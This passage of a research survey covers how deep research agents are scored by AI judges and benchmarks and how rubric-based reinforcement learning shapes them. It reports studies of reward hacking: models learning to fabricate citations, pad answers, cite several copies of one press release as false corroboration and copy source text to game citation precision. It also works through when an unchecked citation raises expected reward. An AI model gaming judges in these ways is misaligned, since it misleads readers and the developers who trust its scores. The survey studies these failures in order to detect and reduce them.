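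People most often wanted a source for medical statements, choosing them 57% to 76% of the time against each other category. But editors had tagged all the medical sentences as needing a medical citation, while most of the other tags marked faults such as unclear wording. The participants may therefore have responded partly to claims that obviously lacked a source, and not only to the medical subject.

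Sentences with numbers won 61.9% of the time, while those with people's names won only 51.7%, although Ando and Harada describe both as sentences for which people typically demand citations. The result for numbers matters for research reports, where an exact figure may be invented or come from a different page. A footnote beside the figure gives readers what they want even if the cited source doesn't contain the figure.

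None of the 11 language models in the study matched the participants' choices more than 62.7% of the time. Only one person judged each pair, so it's impossible to say how much better another person would have done. Most of the models chose sentences with numbers less often than people did, and Mistral Small chose them only 48% of the time. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were within one percentage point of the human rate.

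### Where the claim about more citations fails

No study has had members of the public and researchers vote on the same answers, so the exact reason Search Arena and SciArena disagree is unknown. Part of the disagreement comes from differences in analysis. Using SciArena data, Zhao and colleagues found that the number of citations had a slightly positive effect, while Hou and colleagues found a negative effect after accounting for variety, length and content. Miroyan and colleagues didn't separate variety from number, so a voter who likes answers based on many sources would produce a positive coefficient for citation count in their analysis, even if that voter disliked repeated citations.

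The answers were also produced differently. In Search Arena, each model did its own search, so a longer list of sources could be a sign of wider reading. SciArena gave both models the same passages, so a longer list was not evidence that a model had searched more. Voters could therefore reasonably give more weight to the number of citations in Search Arena.

Neither point easily explains why irrelevant citations went with winning in Search Arena and with losing in SciArena. Both teams used an AI model to label the citations and then counted them in similar ways. Expertise is a plausible reason, because the researchers who voted in SciArena know the literature in their fields and can recognize that a paper doesn't fit a claim, sometimes without opening it. Access to the sources is a less likely reason, because Search Arena's visitors could click on the links too. The subjects also differed,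 and an irrelevant citation may matter more to someone reading about science than to someone choosing a laptop.

The evidence that people prefer more citations is therefore strongest for the general public, and even they mainly prefer answers with references to answers without them. Researchers don't prefer more citations when the extra ones repeat the same sources or don't support the text. The public also tends to favour longer answers, though much less so for simple facts. It is unclear whether researchers do too, because the two datasets give conflicting results.

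AI judges without access to the sources reward varied references and new content, and most also reward length. They can penalize a garbled title, but they are unlikely to detect when an answer misrepresents a real paper.

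## How benchmarks score research reports

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a method for scoring the results, and a leaderboard ranks systems by those scores. A report on an open question has no answer key, so benchmarks for deep research agents usually have an AI judge score reports against a list of criteria. A fault can lower the score only if the criteria cover it and the judge has the information needed to detect it.

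The links that Rao and colleagues tested came from *DeepResearch Bench*, one of the most widely used of these benchmarks. To build it, Du, Xu and colleagues (2025) started with 96,147 questions that people had asked a chatbot with web search. They kept the 44,019 that called for deep research, and had specialists write 100 tasks with a similar mix of subjects. The benchmark scores each report's quality with a method called RACE and its citations with a separate method called FACT.

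### RACE compares a report with a reference

RACE works in four steps:

1. The judge reads the task and gives weights to four dimensions: comprehensiveness, depth, following instructions and readability. It does this several times, and a program averages the weights.
2. For each dimension, the judge writes criteria specific to the task, with weights that add up to 1.
3. The judge reads the report next to a reference report on the same task and scores both on every criterion.
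4. The program combines the scores within each dimension, then across dimensions, which gives each report a total, S.

The final score is

S(report) / (S(report) + S(reference))

A report as good as the reference scores 50%. If the reference totals 8 and the report totals 6, the report scores 6/14, or 43%. Du and colleagues added the reference because judges that saw one report at a time gave nearly everything high marks.

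The reference reports came from Gemini's deep research agent, and the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini's agent came first with 48.9%, ahead of OpenAI's with 47.0% and Perplexity's with 42.3%. Any system would score close to 50% against its own reports, so Gemini's score is partly a result of using its reports as the reference. Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) object in *ResearchRubrics* that scoring with AI-written criteria and references risks being circular.

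The best evidence for RACE is its agreement with human experts. Three experts scored the reports of four agents on each of 50 Chinese tasks. RACE gave the higher score to the same report as the experts' average in 71.3% of pairs, while the experts agreed with one another in 68.4%. RACE's figure may be higher because an average of three experts is steadier than any one of them. Without the reference, agreement fell to 66.6%. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge it was 70.8%, so the result doesn't depend on a Gemini judge. Du and colleagues also found a correlation of 99.5% between RACE's average scores and the experts', but this compares only four systems, and just prompting the judge for a score gave 98.9%.

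None of the four dimensions defined by Du and colleagues measures whether the report is true. A comprehensive report "covers key areas", and a deep one analyses causes, impacts and trends. The judge could write a criterion about accuracy, but it receives no sources, so it would have to rely on its own knowledge. An invented statistic can therefore make an analysis look deeper and raise the score.

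### FACT counts supported citations

FACT does check a report's statements against the sources it links to. A judge extracts each statement that has a link and pairs it with the link. If several statements with the same link give exactly the same fact, the judge keeps only one. A program downloads the text of each linked page, and the judge decides whether the text supports the statement. In a check of 100 pairs, the judge agreed with people on 96% of the pairs that people considered supported and 92% of those they considered unsupported.

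FACT produces two numbers. Citation accuracy is the share of a report's pairs that the page supports, averaged over all tasks. The count of effective citations is the average number of supported pairs per task. An invented example shows how they can disagree:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statements with links, per report | 120 | 40 |
| Supported (effective citations) | 72 | 38 |
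| Unsupported | 48 | 2 |
| Citation accuracy | 60% | 95% |

Agent A leads by almost two to one on effective citations, although two in five of its citations don't support their statements. If it adds 20 more links and only two support their statements, its accuracy drops to 53%, but its lead grows to 74 against 38 because bad citations don't lower the count.

In the published results, Gemini's agent had 111.2 effective citations per report at 81.4% accuracy, and Perplexity's had 31.3 at 90.2%. These figures imply roughly 25 unsupported statements in each Gemini report and three in each Perplexity report. A reader who wants many leads may still prefer Gemini's reports, but Perplexity's are better for someone who plans to copy statements without checking them.

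The number of effective citations can also exceed the number of sources. Ten small facts from one page count as ten citations, and one fact linked to five copies of a press release apparently counts as five, because the judge merges duplicates only when they share a link.

FACT ignores statements without a link, so it does not measure citation recall, which is the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. An agent could raise its accuracy score by leaving its riskiest claims uncited or by citing easy facts that readers don't need.

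### A top quality score and the most fabricated links

Gemini's agent had the highest score on RACE, DeepResearch Bench's measure of report quality. When Rao and colleagues checked the links in its answers, it also had the highest rate of fabricated links, with 13.3% that probably never existed. RACE has no step that would detect such links.

This does not show that RACE favours fabrication, because quality scores and fabrication rates have no clear relation across the ten systems Rao and colleagues measured. The next two systems on quality, OpenAI's agent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had two of the three lowest fabrication rates. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had both the lowest quality score and the lowest fabrication rate.

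A fabricated link can't add to the count of effective citations, because a page that doesn't exist has no text to support a statement. Fabricated links therefore didn't create Gemini's lead on this measure, but they didn't reduce its count either.

### Rubrics that subtract points

A rubric can penalize faults directly. For ResearchRubrics, Sharma and colleagues had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 questions. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to +5, and negative weights apply to faults such as factual errors, irrelevance and wordiness. The judge marks each criterion as satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0), and the score is

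sum of (weight × mark) / sum of the positive weights

One question asks whether social media has done society more good or harm. Its criteria include +5 for identifying at least five areas of society, +3 for mentioning a policy response, and −4 for sweeping, uncited statements about mental health. If these were the only criteria, a report that identified five areas, mentioned no policy response and partly met the negative criterion would score 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 out of 8 points, or 38%.

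Sharma and colleagues also tested a simpler version that counts "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied". The same report then gets 5 out of 8, or 63%, because the penalty disappears. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, agreement with human graders was 0.72 to 0.76 for this version and 0.53 to 0.57 for the three-option version. But agreement is easier with two options than with three, and reports lose no points for partial faults in the simpler version.

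The item about five areas is presence-based, meaning it gives credit for something the report contains. The item about mental health is absence-based, since a report does best by avoiding the fault. But the judge must rely only on the document and doesn't receive the cited pages, so a report can avoid the penalty by adding any citation, even a fabricated one. Criteria about references also make up only 3.5% of the total.

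Longer reports scored somewhat higher. The correlation between word count and score was 0.28 for Gemini's agent and 0.27 for OpenAI's, so length accounts for less than a tenth of the variation in scores. There was no clear correlation for Perplexity's agent, whose reports averaged about 1,800 words, compared with 7,500 for Gemini's.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the pattern mainly to longer reports containing more of the required information. But they concede that ruling out a bias towards length would take an experiment that varies length while keeping the information constant. Their data therefore don't show whether padding raises the score.

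Perplexity's benchmark, *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), has much heavier penalties. Its 100 tasks come from requests whose answers had disappointed Perplexity's users. Experts wrote an average of 39 criteria per task with help from an AI model. A positive criterion earns at most 20 points. Penalties typically range from 10 to 25 points, but the penalty for a dangerous medical recommendation can reach 500. A report's score is its total divided by the maximum possible, with a minimum of zero.

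Only 415 of the 3,934 criteria are negative, however, and very few of those concern facts. The average task has 20.1 criteria that reward a required fact and 0.4 that penalize a factual error. A report that states every required fact and adds ten false claims could get almost full marks for accuracy, because the rubric has no criteria for most false claims.

The table shows the scores as percentages, along with the average amount of text each system produced.

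| System | Overall | Factual accuracy | Breadth and depth | Presentation | Citation quality | Output tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.6) | 70.5 | 67.9 | 66.0 | 90.3 | 64.6 | 8,807 |
| Perplexity (Opus 4.5) | 67.2 | 62.9 | 73.1 | 84.9 | 62.5 | 14,314 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with search | 59.8 | 57.9 | 57.3 | 73.8 | 56.2 | 8,143 |
| Gemini | 59.0 | 54.9 | 59.9 | 87.1 | 51.5 | 22,066 |
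| OpenAI (o3) | 52.1 | 51.4 | 51.4 | 63.2 | 45.8 | 24,944 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 46.7 | 46.7 | 35.7 | 65.4 | 42.1 | 6,174 |
| OpenAI (o4-mini) | 41.9 | 39.7 | 38.7 | 58.1 | 42.5 | 12,615 |

All seven systems scored highest on presentation, and five scored lowest on citation quality. When Zhong and colleagues calculated the unweighted share of criteria each system passed, all seven did worst on factual accuracy. Gemini's reports scored 87% for presentation but 55% for accuracy and 52% for citations, so their presentation was a poor guide to their accuracy or citation quality. The gap doesn't prove that developers neglected accuracy, because stating 20 specific facts correctly may be harder than writing clearly.

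The two systems that produced the most text came fourth and fifth, so more text did not guarantee a higher score. This doesn't contradict the correlation in ResearchRubrics, because that correlation is across reports by the same agent.

Perplexity's own product came first on Perplexity's benchmark. It may have an advantage because the tasks reflect the kind of request its users make. But Zhong and colleagues chose requests it had handled badly and sent back any task on which it scored above 90%, which should lower its score. It also came first with two other judges, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

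The scores depended heavily on the judge. The same reports from the top system scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as judge, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable, but OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 only when Gemini was the judge.

The same problem affects comparisons between papers. *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (September 2026) uses GPT-5.5 as the judge for its RACE scores, while *Dr.Credit* (2026), a paper on training research agents, uses Gemini 3.1 Pro. A difference of a few points between their scores could come from the difference in judges.

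### How well the judges do

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) tested ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark for computer science questions. Its score is the average of four measures: the share of necessary points the report covers, the share of paragraphs that address the question, citation recall, and the share of citations that support their claims. The second measure directly penalizes padding a report with irrelevant paragraphs.

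Experts ranked reports from six systems, three at a time, which gave 600 pairs. The AI judge's overall score matched the experts' preference in 51.6% of pairs, and two experts matched each other in 55.0%. Random guessing would match less than 50% of the time because the experts could also declare a tie. If a tie against a win counts as half an agreement, agreement between experts rises to 82.9%. Much of their disagreement was apparently over whether two reports differed enough to matter.

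The judge was better at ranking whole systems than individual reports. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order, its rankings scored 0.40 against the experts' for systems and 0.25 for individual reports. Averaging over many reports removes some of the noise, so a leaderboard can rank agents roughly correctly even if the judge's score for a particular report is unreliable.

Hwang and colleagues also found that agreement rises when the systems differ clearly in quality. The four agents scored with RACE may just have been easier to tell apart, so its 71.3% doesn't show that RACE is a better method than ScholarQA-CS2.

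The AI judge was more lenient than the experts on citations. When both assessed the same claims, they agreed 69% of the time on whether the sources fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether a citation was relevant to it. The padding measure matched the experts' preferences least often, in only 34.5% of pairs. When experts flagged irrelevant paragraphs themselves, the judge's measure agreed with theirs in only 43% to 55% of pairs, so the mismatch is at least partly because the judge flagged the wrong paragraphs. The experts may also not have minded irrelevant paragraphs much.

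To test LLM judges on longer documents, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected expert judgements on texts averaging more than 9,000 tokens in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*. Most earlier tests of judges used texts of a few hundred tokens. The new benchmark includes 200 reports from DeepResearch Bench and a new set of 640 research reports in Chinese and English that keep their original tables and layout.

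On the DeepResearch Bench reports, GPT-5.2 matched the experts in 47% of comparisons without a rubric and 71% with one. On the new reports, those figures fell to 36% and 44%. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, given a rubric, fell from 72% on the DeepResearch Bench reports to 57% on the new ones. Judges had to predict ties exactly, which lowers all these figures, but the drops suggest that good agreement on one benchmark doesn't carry over to others.

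A reference report can also make a judge agree less with experts. When GPT-5.2 ranked scientific surveys by structure, it matched the experts 72% of the time with a rubric alone and 15% of the time with both a rubric and a reference. The test covered only 41 topics, and references helped several other judges, so the result doesn't count against RACE in general. But it does mean developers need to test each combination of judge and reference.

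*CompareDR* (2026) audits each report separately, compares reports with each other, and does some verification. Its evaluator matched 69 of 80 human preferences, or 86%. It improved most over a simpler method on readability, the easiest quality for a reader to see.

### What each design can distinguish

Suppose two agents each write a report on insomnia treatments. Both reports have eight headings, one per treatment, and 40 working links. The first agent read the trials and compared them, while the second read search previews and wrote a plausible paragraph under each heading. The table shows how well each benchmark design could tell the two reports apart.

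| Design | Researched breadth or listed breadth? | Supported claim or merely linked claim? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RACE | Only if the second report reads as shallow next to the reference | No, because the judge doesn't receive the cited pages |
| FACT | No, because a trivial fact counts as much as a central one | Yes, for statements with links |
| ResearchRubrics | Partly, through criteria on connecting the evidence, but a mention can satisfy many others | No, because the judge uses only the document |
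| DRACO | Partly, because the report must state specific facts correctly, but most false additions cost nothing | Only if the judge reads the source, since a citation to a real primary source can look correct |
| ScholarQA-CS2 | Partly, because it penalizes paragraphs off the question, but a shallow paragraph on insomnia is on topic | Mostly, but the judge works from excerpts, which may omit a qualification |

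Combining FACT with a good rubric would catch more than either alone. But the second agent could still score well if its guesses were right and the linked pages happened to support them. The Oppo team's *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* criticizes DeepResearch Bench for scoring only the final report, not how the agent searched and reasoned. A benchmark would also have to score the second agent's trajectory to detect that it never opened the trials.

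## How training rewards turn these preferences into behaviour

When developers train a model on scores from AI judges, the judges' blind spots affect how the model writes.

### From a score to a habit

Most of the training experiments in this section use a method called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. It repeats four steps for thousands of questions:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
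2. A judge scores each answer.
3. A program subtracts the group's average from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives the answer's advantage.
4. The program adjusts the model so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and those with a negative advantage become less likely.

Suppose three reports score 0.60 and a fourth scores 0.64 because it has ten extra citations. The fourth report's advantage is +1.7, and the others get −0.6. If the fourth had scored 0.90, the advantages would be the same, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. A judge's slight preference for citations can therefore push the model as hard as a strong preference would when the reports are otherwise equally good.

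The score applies to the whole report, so training also reinforces sentences that didn't contribute to it. Over many questions, these accidental effects mostly cancel out, while features that regularly accompany high scores become habits. The model can form these habits without knowing what the judge likes, and whether such a habit amounts to a goal is a separate question.

GRPO also compares answers only within a group, so training can remove a fault only if some of the answers in a group avoid it. If all four reports in a group cite pages that the agent never opened, and the judge deducts the same amount from each, the advantages don't change.

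### When an unchecked citation pays

Suppose an agent can add a citation to a page it hasn't read. Compared with leaving the citation out, it gains b if the judge doesn't catch it and loses c if the judge does. If the judge catches it with probability p, the average gain is

(1 − p) × b − p × c

A bad citation raises a model's average reward when the judge's chance of catching it, p, is below b / (b + c), where b is the reward if the judge misses it and c is the penalty if the judge catches it. If b is 1 point and c is 4 points, the threshold is 20%. A model gains an average of 0.5 points per bad citation if the judge catches 10% of them, and loses an average of 0.5 points if the judge catches 30%.

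If bad citations carry no penalty, adding them raises the expected reward unless the judge catches every one. DeepResearch Bench's count of effective citations would have this flaw if used as a reward, because unsupported citations don't lower it.

To catch a bad citation, a judge has to check it and recognize the fault. A judge that opens 25% of the links and recognizes 60% of the bad citations among them catches only 15% of all bad citations, which is below the 20% threshold.

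A developer can lower the threshold by raising the penalty, but judges also reject good citations by mistake, and the same threshold applies to those. With a penalty of 9 points, the threshold is 10%, so if the judge wrongly rejects more than 10% of good citations, the model will learn to leave them out too. A reward that penalized paywalled links because an automated checker can't open them could teach an agent to avoid citing scientific publishers.

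### Training with a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when a model trains on rubric scores for a long time. The team, from the company Scale AI, used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model that answered from memory. It trained on 12,519 medical or 19,806 science questions, each with its own rubric. The judge marked each criterion as met or not, and the reward was

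(weights of desirable criteria met + weights of undesirable criteria avoided) / sum of all weights

The formula allows for criteria that describe undesirable traits, but these rubrics had none. Instead, they listed the absence of a fault as a desirable trait, such as containing no medically incorrect statements.

The researchers trained the model separately with a weak and a strong judge. They measured both judges against a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, none of which were used in training. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% of each.

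Every 25 training steps, the researchers calculated the share of criteria newly credited to the model that all three panel members rejected. With the weak judge, this share of wrongly credited criteria rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend.

The judge's random errors could explain part of the rise, because they would make up more of the new credits once real improvements ran out. But they would not explain why the weak judge's scores kept climbing after the panel's had levelled off. The model trained with the weak judge also got worse on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors. Its score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its improvement. The model trained with the strong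 judge kept almost all of its gain.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal numbers. They gave full credit to answers that met only part of a criterion, credited statements that the answer implied but didn't make, and accepted passages on the right topic that didn't make the required point. In one case, a judge checked that the answer contained a recommendation but not that the answer explained why it was necessary. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, in similar proportions.

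Larger models had the same problem. With the weak judge, versions of the model with two and four times as many parameters also started near 39% in medicine and rose by about 25 percentage points.

A developer who sees only the training judge's score gets no warning, because that score keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal than a panel. They have the model write answers while seeing the rubric, then measure how likely it would be to write the same answers without it. This likelihood peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in all four main runs, so a developer could use it to decide when to stop training.

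### Training with a strong judge and an incomplete rubric

A better judge applies the rubric more accurately, but it can't penalize a fault the rubric leaves out. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model's answers with those of the model trained on medical questions with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubrics, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without them.

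The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Answers also grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, probably because presence-based criteria, which reward an answer for containing something, held 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, while absence-based criteria held 8.6%. After training, answers met 42.5% of the presence-based criteria, up from 27.6%, and 49.6% of the absence-based criteria, down slightly from 51.6%.

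A hypothetical rubric for a question about migraine shows how a training reward can favour padding. The rubric has ten equally weighted criteria. Nine each require a particular treatment to be mentioned, and the tenth requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short answer that covers four of the treatments without error meets five criteria and scores 0.5. A padded answer that mentions seven but includes a false claim about one of them meets seven criteria and scores 0.7.

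If the model writes both answers in the same group, GRPO reinforces the padded one, even though the judge correctly withheld credit for the false statement. The padded answer would score lower only if the criterion about false statements had more than three times the weight of each other criterion, or over a quarter of the total weight. Even then, a second false statement would not lower the score further, because the answer has already failed that criterion.

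The comparison without rubrics is also biased, against answers that make more claims. Judges were told to rate a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counted false claims, so an answer could score lower just by making more claims. In the study's data, answers that met more presence-based criteria contained more false claims, but the proportion of claims that were false was no higher. The trained model may therefore not have become less accurate per claim, though readers would still see more false statements.

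The model trained with the strong judge also improved on HealthBench, but about three quarters of that benchmark's weight is presence-based too. The results were less one-sided in science, where the same model won 37.6% of comparisons without a rubric.

There was only one training run per setting, apart from the repeats with larger models, so some differences may be due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues also didn't vary the balance of presence-based and absence-based criteria, so they have not proved that the imbalance caused the behaviour. Since none of the models searched or cited web pages, the experiment doesn't show how the same rewards would affect a deep research agent.

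### Evidence from models that cite

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) tested whether fabricated citations become more common during training. The study compared successive versions of three open-weight models, without search tools, on 900 questions about court cases, scientific papers and medical research. For questions about obscure but real sources, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 4.8% in the base models, which had only learned to continue text, to 56.7% in the final versions.

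Most of the rise in fabricated citations came before any training on preferences or rewards. After fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, the odds of a fabricated citation were already ten times those of the base models. They rose to 17 times after training on preferences and stayed there after the last stage. The odds rose partly because the models learned to cite. For one model, 5% of the base version's answers contained any citation, compared with 76% of the final version's.

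Rewards may still have contributed indirectly, because example answers can come from a model already trained on rewards. But the results don't show that preference training was the main cause. They also contradict Naboulsi's preregistered prediction that fabrication would rise most for obscure sources, where making something up can gain a model the most reward.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. The share of the trained models' answers with a fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74% when the prompt asked for at least two citations, but only to 45% when it asked for a longer answer without mentioning sources.

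To test what a careless grader would reward, Naboulsi built a scorer that used only surface features, such as the number of citations. It rated the final version of a model above the base version in 86% of pairs, mainly because the final version cited more. But the scorer had apparently been trained to distinguish trained models from base models in another family. The result therefore shows that trained models are easy to recognize by their citations, but not that the judges used in real training share the scorer's preference. Naboulsi concludes that fake citations may be reward hacking, but that this is unproven. Proving it would require changing the reward during training.

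Some evidence comes from search agents. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 answers from the reinforcement learning logs of Tencent's search assistant, Yuanbao. All had passed the company's automatic check of the final answer. Of these, 33.2% cited several web addresses that all traced back to the same origin, as when three news sites repeat one press release. Another 12.5% missed a conflict between their sources.

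These answers look as if several independent sources support them, and a reward based only on the final answer doesn't penalize this. But the researchers didn't compare the assistant with an earlier version, so the behaviour could have existed before the training.

Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) describe in *DR Tulu* how an agent rewarded for citation precision can copy sentences word for word from its sources. A source always supports its own words, so the citations are perfect, but the agent has done little to analyse or combine what it found. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

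They also ran something close to a controlled test by splitting one training run into two versions, one with a reward for citations and one without. The two performed about equally well on benchmarks. But the reward encouraged citations that support the claims, so the result doesn't show what rewarding the number of citations alone would do.

### Penalties for length

The simplest way to discourage padding is to penalize length. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) did this in another field, emotion recognition. During development, the model learned to list many emotion words, because each extra word was another chance to match the correct answer. *AffectGPT-RL* therefore multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of words in the list and in the correct answer.

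A research question has no correct answer whose length a developer could use in this way. Suppose the padded answer about migraine is three times as long as the short one, and a length penalty lowers its score from 0.7 to 0.4. The short answer then wins. But an answer of the same length that covers six treatments without a mistake would also drop from 0.7 to 0.4. The penalty makes the model write less but doesn't teach it which passages to cut.

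### Rubrics that change during training

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) describes reward hacking as overfitting to a fixed rubric. The model learns to satisfy the listed criteria instead of the broader quality they stand for. One response is to keep changing the criteria.

A language model wrote the rubrics used to train DR Tulu, a small deep research agent from the University of Washington, the Allen Institute for AI and other institutions. Before training, the model searched the web for each question and wrote an initial rubric based on the results. During training, it compared the agent's latest answers to each question with one another and wrote new criteria. Some rewarded useful information that the agent had discovered, and others penalized bad habits, such as copying text from sources.

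The agent had already learned from about 16,000 examples generated by GPT-5. Reinforcement learning then raised its average score on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6, about the same as OpenAI's deep research agent. Most of this gain remained without the changing rubrics. When Shao and colleagues kept only the initial rubrics, the average score was at most 2 points lower.

The initial rubrics worked better when their author could search the web. In a shorter experiment, the researchers used one general rubric for every question. This raised the score on the literature benchmark ScholarQA-CS2 from 73.4 to 80.6 but lowered scores on the other three benchmarks. A developer who looked only at ScholarQA-CS2 would have thought the agent was improving at research in general.

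The method also has a gap, because the new criteria can catch a trick while it is spreading but not once every answer uses it. To keep the rubric short, the system discards any criterion on which all the answers in a group score the same, even if it penalizes a fault they all share. Such a criterion couldn't affect GRPO anyway.

Shan and Shao warn that a rubric and a model that change together can form a feedback loop in which the criteria drift from what the developers wanted. The benchmark results can't rule this out, because AI judges using rubrics gave most of the scores. Shao and colleagues also found that a higher reward during training did not always lead to a higher benchmark score.

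### Leaving out criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) left the rubric unchanged but ignored a random share of its criteria at each training step, so the model couldn't rely on any particular one. They scored all the answers in a group on the same remaining criteria, which kept the scores comparable.

They first showed the problem without dropout. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the model's answers to questions from other benchmarks. On medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. On science questions, Sonnet's score fell about 22 points from its peak. By then, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer ran to the maximum length.

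Leaving out half of the criteria at each step raised the stronger judge's average score late in training by 2 points in medicine and 7 points in science. The peak scores barely changed, so the method mainly slowed the decline. The science score still fell by 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 when all the criteria were used.

This fits the mathematics, because each criterion keeps its relative influence on the reward when averaged over many random draws, so a trick that satisfies it still raises the reward. Yang and colleagues suggest that the added noise particularly slows down tricks that depend on a single criterion, but they present this as an intuition, not an established mechanism.

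Rubrics often also contain several versions of the same requirement. If the program drops half of the criteria at random, three near-copies all disappear in only about one step in eight. The researchers therefore tested a version that drops similar criteria together, which raised the late score by another 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Leaving out too many criteria does harm. In medicine, dropping 60% of them gave a slightly lower score than dropping none, perhaps because the rest no longer covered everything that matters. Nearly all the results come from single training runs, and some of the differences are small. In science, none of the 8-billion-parameter models met more than 0.5% of the criteria about citations, so the experiment provides almost no evidence about citing.

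Dropout also can't add what the rubric lacks. If no criterion penalizes false statements, no random selection of criteria will either.

### Rewards that check evidence across sources

The most direct change is to give the judge the sources. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to read the question, the retrieved pages and the answer, and check the answer in stages. The checks stop at the first failure, and the reward depends on how many stages the answer passes.

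They used this reward to train another model, Qwen3-8B, to write answers from pages that a search had already retrieved. Gemini 3.1 Pro then judged the answers Qwen3-8B gave to 512 questions before and after the training. The table shows where the answers failed.

| Result | Reward | Answers before | Answers after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No relevant citation for the main claim | 0 | 186 | 20 |
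| Only one supporting source | 0.17 | 42 | 4 |
| Several sources with the same origin | 0.33 | 123 | 172 |
| Missed a conflict between sources | 0.50 | 63 | 110 |
| Summarized the evidence or attributed a conflict poorly | 0.67 | 53 | 123 |
| Weighed conflicting sources poorly | 0.83 | 20 | 33 |
| Passed every check | 1 | 25 | 50 |

The average result rose from 2.83 to 4.19 on a scale where the first row counts as 1 and the last as 7. The number of answers that passed every check doubled, but only to about one in ten. Much of the improvement came from answers that had no relevant citation before training and had one afterwards.

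But readers would see false corroboration more often, since the share of all answers citing several sources with the same origin rose from 24% to 34%. This was partly because far more answers reached the check for shared origins. Among those that did, the share that failed fell from 43% to 35%.

The reward itself may encourage redundant citations. An answer with one good source earns 0.17, and citing a second copy of the same press release raises that to 0.33. When all the retrieved pages trace back to one origin, an honest answer can earn at most 0.33, and only by including a redundant citation. Giving extra credit for a second source only when it is shown to be independent would remove this incentive.

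The judge also checks only whether the answer handles the retrieved pages well, not whether those pages are true. Zhao and colleagues therefore recommend combining the judge with a check of the final answer. Because the pages were fixed in advance, the training could not teach the model to search for better ones.

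## Checking a report and the agent's log

A person checking a report can start with quick tests, then read the sources only for citations that pass. The table lists six checks, from fastest to slowest. The first four roughly follow the levels that a citation can reach, and the last two look for what the report leaves out.

| Check | Faults it catches | Faults it misses | Does it need the log? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
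| Pair each claim with its citations | Citations with no entry in the reference list, entries the text never cites | Anything wrong with the sources | No |
| Look up each source and compare its details | Fabricated citations, stale links, wrong authors or years | Real sources that the agent didn't read or that don't support the claim | No |
| Compare the citations with the agent's searches and page openings | Sources that no search returned, pages the agent never opened | Sources that the agent read and misreported | Yes |
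| Compare each claim with the cited passage | Unsupported citations | Sources that the agent found only after writing the claim | No, but the log may hold the text the agent received |
| Find claims that lack a needed citation | Figures and accounts of checks with no source | False claims with a source that repeats them | No, but the log can show where the claim came from |
| Look for contrary evidence that the report omits | One-sided conclusions | Evidence that neither the agent nor the auditor found | Yes, to learn whether the agent saw the evidence |

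None of these checks detects padding, which requires something like the deletion test.

### Reading the references and looking them up

A program can do the first check without an AI model if the report uses a regular format. Onweller and colleagues' program recognizes five ways of writing a citation, including footnotes and ranges such as 1–3, which it expands into separate references.

PDFs are harder, because a program has to work out where each reference begins and which words are the title. In *Source or It Didn't Happen*, Li, Lin and Ma (2026) found that a program with fixed rules extracted the authors correctly from 85.6% of references. This rose to 98.2% when a language model reread the text. A name misread at this stage looks like a wrong author in the next check.

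For a web link, the second check can be as simple as requesting the page, which is what the link-checking tool urlhealth does. For a scholarly reference, the checker has to find a record of the work and compare the title, authors, year and other details. CiteTracer, the system that Li and colleagues built, searches in four stages and stops as soon as it finds a record that confirms the reference:

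1. It looks in a store of references that it has already confirmed.
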